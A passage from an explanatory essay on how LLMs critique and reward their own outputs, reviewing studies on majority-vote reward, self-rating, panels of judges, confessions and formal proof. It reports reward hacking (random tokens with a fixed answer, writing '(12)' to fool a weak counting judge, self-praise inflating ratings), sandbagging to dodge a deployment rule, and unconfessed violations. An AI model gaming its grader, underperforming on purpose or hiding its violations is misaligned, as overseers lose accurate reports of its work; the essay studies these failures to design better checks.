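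In *SERL* (2025), one model compares its own answers in pairs and also earns a reward for making coherent judgments. This training raised Qwen3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general requests, from 52.4% to 59.9%. These methods can make a judge more careful, but they add no judgment from outside the model. A judge that always prefers the more confident answer is perfectly coherent, and when the same model grades that judge's decisions, it will probably endorse the preference.

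### Agreement as the reward

Questions with a definite answer allow a simpler reward. Shafayat and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem. Without using an answer key, they gave a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer was the most common of the 32, and 0 otherwise.

At first this worked about as well as training with the key. On three competitions the model hadn't trained on, its peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's. With two of the three training sets, the peak matched the one reached with the key. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped.

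The collapsed model wrote an essentially random string of tokens followed by nearly the same final answer, whatever the question. This strategy earns full reward because if all 32 solutions end in "7", every one of them matches the majority. On hard problems, it may be easier to learn than the mathematics.

Shafayat and colleagues prevented the collapse in several ways. A developer can use a small set of problems with known answers to find where accuracy peaks, and stop training there. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO kept accuracy rising through three passes over the data, even when the researchers chose the easy problems by how often the model's answers agreed with each other.

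The most informative remedy was to have the original model vote on every problem once, store the winning answers and use them as a fixed answer key. Training was then much more stable, and the model did about as well as it had with fresh votes. The stored answers contained all of the original model's mistakes, so the remedy did not make errors independent. It prevented the collapse just by stopping the model from changing the standard.

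### How a confident mistake gains probability

A fixed standard doesn't help with a question that the model usually gets wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what a majority reward does to a single question. If p is the probability of the majority answer, a full update changes it to

p × k / (p × k + 1 − p),

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. The update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by k. Real training steps move only part of the way, but in the same direction.

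Suppose a car drives to a town at 60 km/h and returns at 40 km/h. Its average speed is 48 km/h, because it spends longer on the slower leg. In 70% of its attempts, a model averages the two speeds and answers 50. In the rest, it answers 48. Among 32 attempts, 50 will be the majority answer about 99% of the time. The table shows how often the model answers correctly if each update doubles the odds of whichever answer earns the reward.

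| Full updates | Majority answer rewarded | Right answer rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 46% |
| 2 | 10% | 63% |
| 3 | 5% | 77% |
| 5 | 1% | 93% |

As with MACA, dissenting answers nearly disappear. Two attempts at the question disagree 42% of the time before training and less than 3% after five updates.

The same arithmetic explains the early gains. If a model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and spreads the other 60% over many wrong answers, the right answer is the most common one, and training can push it towards 100%. Training concentrates probability on answers the model already favours, which He and colleagues call sharpening. They prove that repeated updates lead the model to always give the answer that was most common at the start, provided that this answer remains the most common and every update raises its probability.

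They also tested sharpening on individual problems by training a small Qwen3 model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, and rewarding it for confidence in its own text. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Rewarding a model for wrong solutions can still help it on other problems. When He and colleagues trained the model on problems where the highest reward usually went to a wrong solution, it began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. These were the same two it had corrected in the first experiment, where the highest-rewarded attempts had usually been right. So the training seems to have made the model more decisive in general, which helps wherever the answer it favours is correct.

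On larger datasets, all five rewards they tried, one based on majority votes and four on confidence, first raised accuracy and then lowered it. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition, because a model can easily predict a repeated phrase. Majority voting declined more slowly, but even with the most stable settings it collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

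*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* traces the same problem to rewards that are noisy, depend too closely on the model's own predictions, and overestimate wrong answers more than they underestimate right ones. Random noise alone would partly cancel out over many questions, but a model's confidence in a misconception won't, because it biases the reward in the same direction every time the question comes up.

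He and colleagues don't analyse models that score answers against a rubric, so their theorem doesn't cover them. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a theory of self-rewarding training, but it defines the model's score for an answer as the logarithm of the probability that the model writes it. With that score, the model can never rate an answer it is unlikely to write above one it is likely to write. A model that uses a rubric sometimes can, when it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them, so training on its judgments may leave more room for improvement than this theory allows.

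### A model that chose its own reward

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026) removed the rubric as well. Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, answered 2,400 prompts, most of them about itself, AI risk or moral dilemmas. After each answer, it chose a reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and that number was used for reinforcement learning. In half of the 60 runs, when asked for the reward, the model was also told that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, it was asked only what reward the answer should get.

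The runs began with the same model and the same prompts in the same order, but no two ended up quite alike. Some of the trained models claimed feelings much as a person might. Others professed love for the universe, spoke like loyal members of a political party or produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, whereas trained ones gave identities from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. (The claims about feelings need care, because many of the trained models said yes to almost any question.)

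Some trained models praised their own answers, for example by announcing "a full Band 10/10". Training rewarded the rating only for being a valid number, so it didn't directly teach the model to rate generously. But the model read its answer just before rating it, and a high number is a natural continuation of an answer that already claims top marks. The model had no independent view of its answer, so training came to favour answers that raised their own ratings this way.

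Zhong describes the work as "mostly a toy project", with few of the design choices tested separately. It uses one very small model and questions that mostly have no right answer, so it provides little evidence about self-reward in mathematics or code. The variety is still interesting, because one might expect sharpening to produce 60 similar results. A possible reason is that open questions have no clear majority answer to converge on, so small random differences early in a run can determine which kind of answer the model learns to reward.

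Any critic used as a training target, whether inside or outside the model, can become less useful as a check, because training reinforces whatever raises the score it gives.

### Rising scores without any training

Scores can also drift away from quality while the weights stay fixed. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5, an older model, as both the author and the judge of college application essays. The judge gave feedback and a score out of 10 on each of 23 essays written by people, the author rewrote the essay, and the cycle repeated five times. Human annotators, three for each essay, scored every version using the same rubric and without seeing the other versions.

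The judge and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. In later rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the annotators', which improved much less and fell in the last round. The two agreed well only on grammar and punctuation, where both gave steadily higher scores. The annotators found that depth, detail and style levelled off or got worse.

Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge exploited the same shortcuts because they were the same model. But in one of their controls, a second GPT-3.5 judge with the same weights saw each essay without the preceding conversation and gave scores close to the annotators'. Shared weights alone therefore can't have caused the inflation.

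The shared conversation seems to have mattered more. When author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger when both saw three rounds instead of one. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although with only 23 starting essays a moderate gap could have gone undetected. A judge that can see its own earlier advice may partly be scoring whether the author followed it.

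GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but less, and human ratings of its later essays were rising. Pan and colleagues never used different models to write and judge the essays, so the experiment can't show whether a separate judge would have inflated scores less when it shared the writer's conversation.

### Gains without an outside critic

Some researchers report good results from models that learn without an outside critic. In *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, Zhao et al. used only a model's confidence in its own text as the reward. Their method, Intuitor, did as well on mathematics benchmarks as training with correct answers, and carried over better to programming. Of the five measures that He and colleagues tested, this confidence measure was one of the two that declined most slowly. The two results are compatible if Intuitor's training ended before the decline.

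*Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models* (Parab, 2026) trains a model to challenge its own solutions. The model solves a problem, generates a question about what would follow if a particular step were wrong, and writes one to three alternative solutions in response. Training compares all the solutions and rewards those that correct a mistake in the first. Parab reports that the trained model keeps some of the benefit when it isn't prompted to question itself.

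Part of the reward depends on whether the final answer matches the answer key, so the standard comes from outside the model, even though no outside model criticises the solutions. The loop is therefore closer to DeepSeekMath-V2's, which was grounded in experts' marks, than to self-reward.

The size of the benefit is also unclear. The paper's summary reports gains of 6.7 to 12.4 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step prompting, but its detailed GSM8K results show gains of 0.2 to 2.7 points. The largest was for a Llama model with one billion parameters, which went from 33.1% to 35.8%. Parab also describes the comparison model in two ways, once as trained identically but without the self-questioning and once as not trained at all. If the second description is right, training with the answer key may explain some of the gain.

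*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals that self-improvement loops rely on, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. It observes that the strongest demonstrated improvement comes from the strongest signals. A study by He and colleagues found early evidence for this. Their model kept improving when it verified its own answers on tasks where checking is much easier than solving, without the collapse they saw when they rewarded confidence.

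### Whether self-training adds new abilities

Even a perfect checker may not take a model beyond what it can already do. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B and a small programming language for transforming text such as names and dates. The model saw two examples of a transformation and had to write a program that also worked on other inputs. An interpreter ran each program, so its correctness was certain. The model then trained on its own successful programs, in two rounds.

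The table gives the share of 200 tasks for which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Before self-training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The trained model did better with eight attempts, but the earlier version overtook it with 64. This happened in all four training runs, on both sets of tasks. Strozzi calls this effect amplification, meaning that self-training made rare successes common without extending the range of problems the model could solve.

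To see how both results can occur together, suppose a model succeeds on each of two tasks in 5% of its attempts. It has a 34% chance of solving each task at least once in eight attempts, and a 96% chance in 64 attempts. Training then raises the success rate per attempt to 40% on the first task and lowers it to 0.5% on the second. The average chance of solving a task rises from 34% to 51% with eight attempts, but falls from 96% to 64% with 64 attempts.

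An exact checker prevents the model from learning to repeat its mistakes, but it can reward only programs the model has written. In the tests with 64 attempts, the earlier version wrote a program that fitted the two visible examples for 79% of the easier tasks, but one that also worked on the other inputs for only 68%.

This may be a limit of Strozzi's method rather than of self-training in general. The experiment used one small model and two rounds of fine-tuning. Strozzi also discusses the ProRL project, in which much longer reinforcement learning on varied tasks let models solve problems that the original model had not solved in any of its attempts. Measures that kept the models exploring may explain the different result.

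Strozzi's experiment also included a critic built on the same base model as the generator. It chose among programs that fitted the visible examples, and its choices never served as a reward. When those programs disagreed on other inputs, the critic picked a working one 92.5% of the time, compared with 53.3% for a simple selection rule. This is a strong result for a critic that shares most of its weights with the generator. But as self-training went on, the candidate programs disagreed on fewer tasks, so the critic could prevent fewer mistakes.

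## Ways to restore separation between author and critic

### A new conversation

The least compute-intensive way to restore most of the critic's independence is to have the same model review the finished work in a new conversation, which takes one extra call.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces written by Claude Opus 4.6, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. (This is not the Song who worked on *Mind the Gap*.) Each piece contained five planted errors. Claude reviewed the pieces in four ways, and a program matched its findings to the planted errors. F1 combines the two shares in the table into one score.

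| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| New conversation, with the user's request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| New conversation, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

Reviewing the work by itself in a new conversation was clearly better than the second review in the old conversation, but not significantly better than the first review there. Song originally reported a larger advantage, then discovered that most of the findings in one same-conversation run appeared word for word in the script that saved the results, and excluded that run. With it included, reviewing in a new conversation would have been significantly better than all three alternatives.

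The experiment may also understate the benefit. Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation probably contained no reasoning in their favour. When a model reviews a real mistake in the conversation where it made it, the reasoning behind the mistake is still in the context. Khullar and colleagues tested that situation with models' own patches and found a clear advantage for a new context.

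*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent for research mathematics that separates the two roles. One part writes a solution, a second checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the attempts run out. All three use a Gemini base model. The developers had noticed that once they separated a model's final answer from its thinking, the model could recognise flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that training may encourage a model to guess or bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. They didn't test either explanation.

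Aletheia scored 93% on 30 olympiad-level problems without tools. DeepMind's Deep Think system scored lower with the same base model, however much computation it used. But Aletheia also revises its answers and can decline to give one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of its separate checker.

Aletheia did much worse on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. The checker approved answers to 212 of them. Mathematicians could judge 200 of these answers, and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct but answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Only 13 correctly answered the intended question.

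The checker rejected many answers. Aletheia gave no answer or a flawed one on 625 problems, and the checker approved a flawed answer on only 22% of these. But right answers were so rare that the checker still approved more wrong answers than right ones. The base model dated from November 2025, and Feng and colleagues say its successor two months later was substantially stronger.

### Withholding the author's reasoning

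A developer can also choose what the critic sees. *LOCI* (Bousselham, Caron and colleagues, 2026) gives Gemini 2.5 Pro two roles in answering questions about small details in images. A locator crops the parts of the image that seem relevant, and a critic decides whether the crops contain enough evidence for an answer. If they don't, the critic specifies what to look for next.

On 191 questions, the locator alone reached 89.2% accuracy. Adding a critic that saw the question, the image and the crops raised this to 92.7%. When the critic could also read the locator's reasoning, accuracy fell to 87.2%, lower than with no critic. Bousselham and colleagues found that the locator's mistaken explanations could lead the critic to accept the wrong crops after a few rounds. The two critics differ by only about ten questions, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

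The procedure alone can't explain the gain, because a single agent that followed the same steps with its own reasoning in view reached only 85.9%. More computation didn't replace the separation either. Choosing the best of ten attempts used almost ten times as many tokens and reached 89.0%.

The critic loses little here without the explanation because it can look at the image itself. Leaving out the user's request would be riskier in most work, since a reviewer who doesn't know what the user wanted can't tell when a sound program solves the wrong problem. A sensible default is to give the critic the request and the evidence, but not the author's argument.

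### A different model

A model with different weights may notice different errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the same 30 pieces as Claude. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, whereas two reviews by Claude found 64.

However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 of 145 errors compared with 82. That difference was not significant, so GPT-5.4 may have helped mainly because it was a good reviewer. The two models' misses were also not independent. Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64, so if their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 between them instead of 85.

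Song also measured the overlap between two reviews, which is the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. Two Claude reviews in new conversations overlapped by 52% on average. A review in the old conversation and one in a new conversation overlapped by 60%, so the new conversation doesn't seem to have changed which errors Claude noticed. Claude and GPT-5.4 overlapped by 46%.

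An outside model also has its own gaps. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing itself. By a rough keyword count, 9% of the outside models' false alarms came from their own training, most often when they claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports a more direct comparison between self-checking and a separate observer. Leni, a company that sells an AI business analyst, has Claude Opus 4.6 edit spreadsheets. LibreOffice then recalculates every formula, and a small model trained for the purpose compares the results with the user's request. If the small model finds a discrepancy, Claude tries to fix it.

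With the small model as observer, this loop rescued 6 of 400 tasks that would otherwise have failed. When Claude compared the results itself, the loop rescued 2. On a separate set of questions with invented premises, the share that the system correctly rejected fell by 4 to 5 percentage points when the generating model also judged the premises.

This is weak evidence for independence itself. Each comparison comes from a single run by the company that sells the product, and the spreadsheet result depends on four tasks. The small model was also trained specifically for its job, partly on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.6, so it may have learned some of the generator's misconceptions. Dastidar points out that a test with a leading model from another provider as the observer is still missing. But each check by the small model costs roughly a tenth as much as one by a leading model.

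### How many votes nine judges carry

If one outside model isn't independent enough, a developer might use a panel of models from several companies. Posts such as *9 Judges, 2 Votes* have spread the claim that nine judges provide only about two votes' worth of information. It comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a study at Apple. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

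For every two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. It is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items, and 0 if one judge's errors say nothing about the other's. Averaging k independent votes reduces the variance of a single vote to 1/k of its value. If the votes have an average correlation of φ, the variance falls only to (1 + (k − 1) × φ)/k. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would reduce the variance by the same amount:

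effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even on the 319 pairs where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

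Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation between judges was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

The figure of two votes applies to this panel and this kind of question. Some of the pairs are ambiguous, and the models may share a looser idea of what counts as a contradiction than the annotators had. In about half of the errors that all nine models made, they called something a contradiction when it wasn't. Kohli allowed for difficulty by measuring how much people disagreed, but some questions may be hard only for models. Jo and colleagues raised a similar objection to earlier studies.

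The number was similar for code, though. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge programs and found an average correlation of 0.28. By the same formula, their votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

### Separate rewards

A critic with different weights can still lose its value if developers train the generator to satisfy it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a deliberately weak judge supplied the reward. In one task, the model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge's scores rose while the answers got worse according to a stronger evaluator.

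The stronger evaluator could detect the decline because its verdicts weren't used as the reward. Keeping a critic out of training restores its independent incentive and protects its standard, since the model can't be trained to exploit its weaknesses. However, the developer then can't train the model on the critic's objections. Even using the critic to choose among versions of the model weakens this protection somewhat, because a version that happens to fool it is more likely to be chosen.

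OpenAI's confessions method uses the same model as author and critic but rewards the two roles separately. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, a system message prompts it to report on that answer. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. Another model scores the report only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a test and admits it keeps the reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for admitting it.

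*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why scoring a model's confession separately from its task should favour honesty even if the judge is fallible. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on the task. Lying in the confession might also work half the time, but the model can instead point to the exact line where it cheated. If the judge can confirm such an admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward for the confession.

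The experiment with the weak judge supports this argument. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate over training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations. Across OpenAI's tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average.

As OpenAI words it, that figure is a share of all answers rather than of violations. If the model broke instructions in 20% of its answers, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its violations.

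Most of the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions therefore make the critic's incentive independent of the author's, but not its errors or its view. If a model wrongly believes that its cache patch is complete, it can honestly say so. Barak and colleagues hope that access to the activations behind the answer will help the model report on itself, but they haven't yet compared its confessions about its own work with its reports on another model's work.

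The argument also becomes weaker when the flaw is subtle. A judge can easily check an admission that points to the faulty line, but it has to find the fault itself to reject a false claim that nothing is wrong. If it accepts false claims 95% of the time and recognises honest admissions 90% of the time, lying earns more reward than admitting the flaw.

Barak and colleagues add that a model might confess truthfully to what developers ask about and leave out anything they didn't know to ask about. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the trained model often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't mention trying to avoid a rule against deploying high scorers. A confession also comes after the answer, so it can reveal bad behaviour but can't prevent it.

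### Running the work

A test suite checks a program's output rather than its plausibility, so it can catch an error that every model on a panel would overlook. One problem in Shu's study is to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. For n ≥ 2, the answer is 18 × 10^(n−2), and a program used this formula. Four of the seven judges rejected the program, one of them after a mistaken derivation of its own, but it passed the tests.

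Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each problem's tests. The effective number of votes hardly changed, but accuracy on 3,241 programs rose from 82.4% to 85.6% when the replaced vote came from the majority side. Changing one vote can't overturn a majority wider than four to three, so the tests couldn't correct 370 of the panel's 569 errors.

Using the tests alone gave 87.6% accuracy, so a developer with tests this good should probably rely on them rather than count them as one vote among seven. But Shu's setting favours the tests because the full test suite defined which programs were correct, so a partial run could pass a faulty program but never fail a correct one. Real tests can be wrong or, like the one for the cache patch, have the same gap as the program.

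A model may also have to interpret a tool's output. In Leni's spreadsheets, LibreOffice recalculated the values, but the small model had to judge whether they matched the request. All eight errors it flagged were real, but it approved 32 other spreadsheets that were wrong.

### Formal proof

Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step against fixed logical rules. Suppose a generator and its critic have both learned the false rule that the order of two limits can always be swapped. The critic will accept a proof that relies on this rule, but Lean will reject it unless the proof establishes the conditions that allow the swap. Training the generator changes neither Lean's rules nor how Lean applies them. Unless the checker has a bug, it will therefore not share the model's errors about whether a proof establishes the formal statement.

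Someone still has to translate the original claim into that formal statement, and Lean can't check whether the translation is right. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as a closed interval) attains its maximum. One plausible translation is false, and so can't be proved, because it doesn't require the set to contain any points. Another requires only that for each point there is some point where the function is at least as large, which is trivially true because the two points can be the same. Lean would accept a proof of this second translation, even though it doesn't establish that a maximum exists.

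Such mistranslations are common. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements. Lean accepted 87.2% of a tool-using agent's translations as well formed, but only 57.7% also had the right meaning according to two model judges from different families. The judges tended to be too strict, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

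The agent's translations became well formed more often mainly because it had access to Lean's feedback, but nearly half of that improvement came from statements that failed the test of meaning. The feedback helps a generator satisfy the checker, but the result isn't always what the user wanted.

Developers can warn the model about this. The instructions in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbid weakening a claim to make its proof succeed, and include the line "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem", where "sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. But this asks the generator to check its own translation, which makes it an internalised critic again. Such checking can fail badly, as when Aletheia gave 50 correct answers to the wrong questions. Lean would also have accepted a formal proof of the same misreadings.

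### A person

Human review can restore an independent standard, because only the person who asked the question can say for certain what it meant. *9 Judges, 2 Votes* cites 2011 American guidance for banks, under which a good challenge to a statistical model depends on the reviewer's incentives, competence and influence. A person with no stake in the result may still lack competence or influence.

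Competent reviewers are scarce in research mathematics. Most of the people who first screened Aletheia's 212 approved answers weren't experts on those problems. Feng and colleagues accepted noisier judgments at this stage to reduce the load on a smaller group of specialists. Even specialists can disagree. On one problem from another test, only five of seven experts rated Aletheia's solution correct.

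Letting a model filter the answers first saves time but limits which mistakes people can catch. Aletheia returned no answer to 488 of the Erdős problems, so if its checker wrongly rejected a correct solution to one of them, the mathematicians never saw it.

People's errors are correlated too. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison is biased in people's favour because the annotators' most common label defined the right answer, so a misconception most of them shared could never count as an error.

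A developer can reserve human attention for what a program can't check. If Lean has verified a long proof, a mathematician needs to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses. Reading these is less work, but it still takes care. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the people who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, needed many revisions before their formal specification matched the behaviour they intended.
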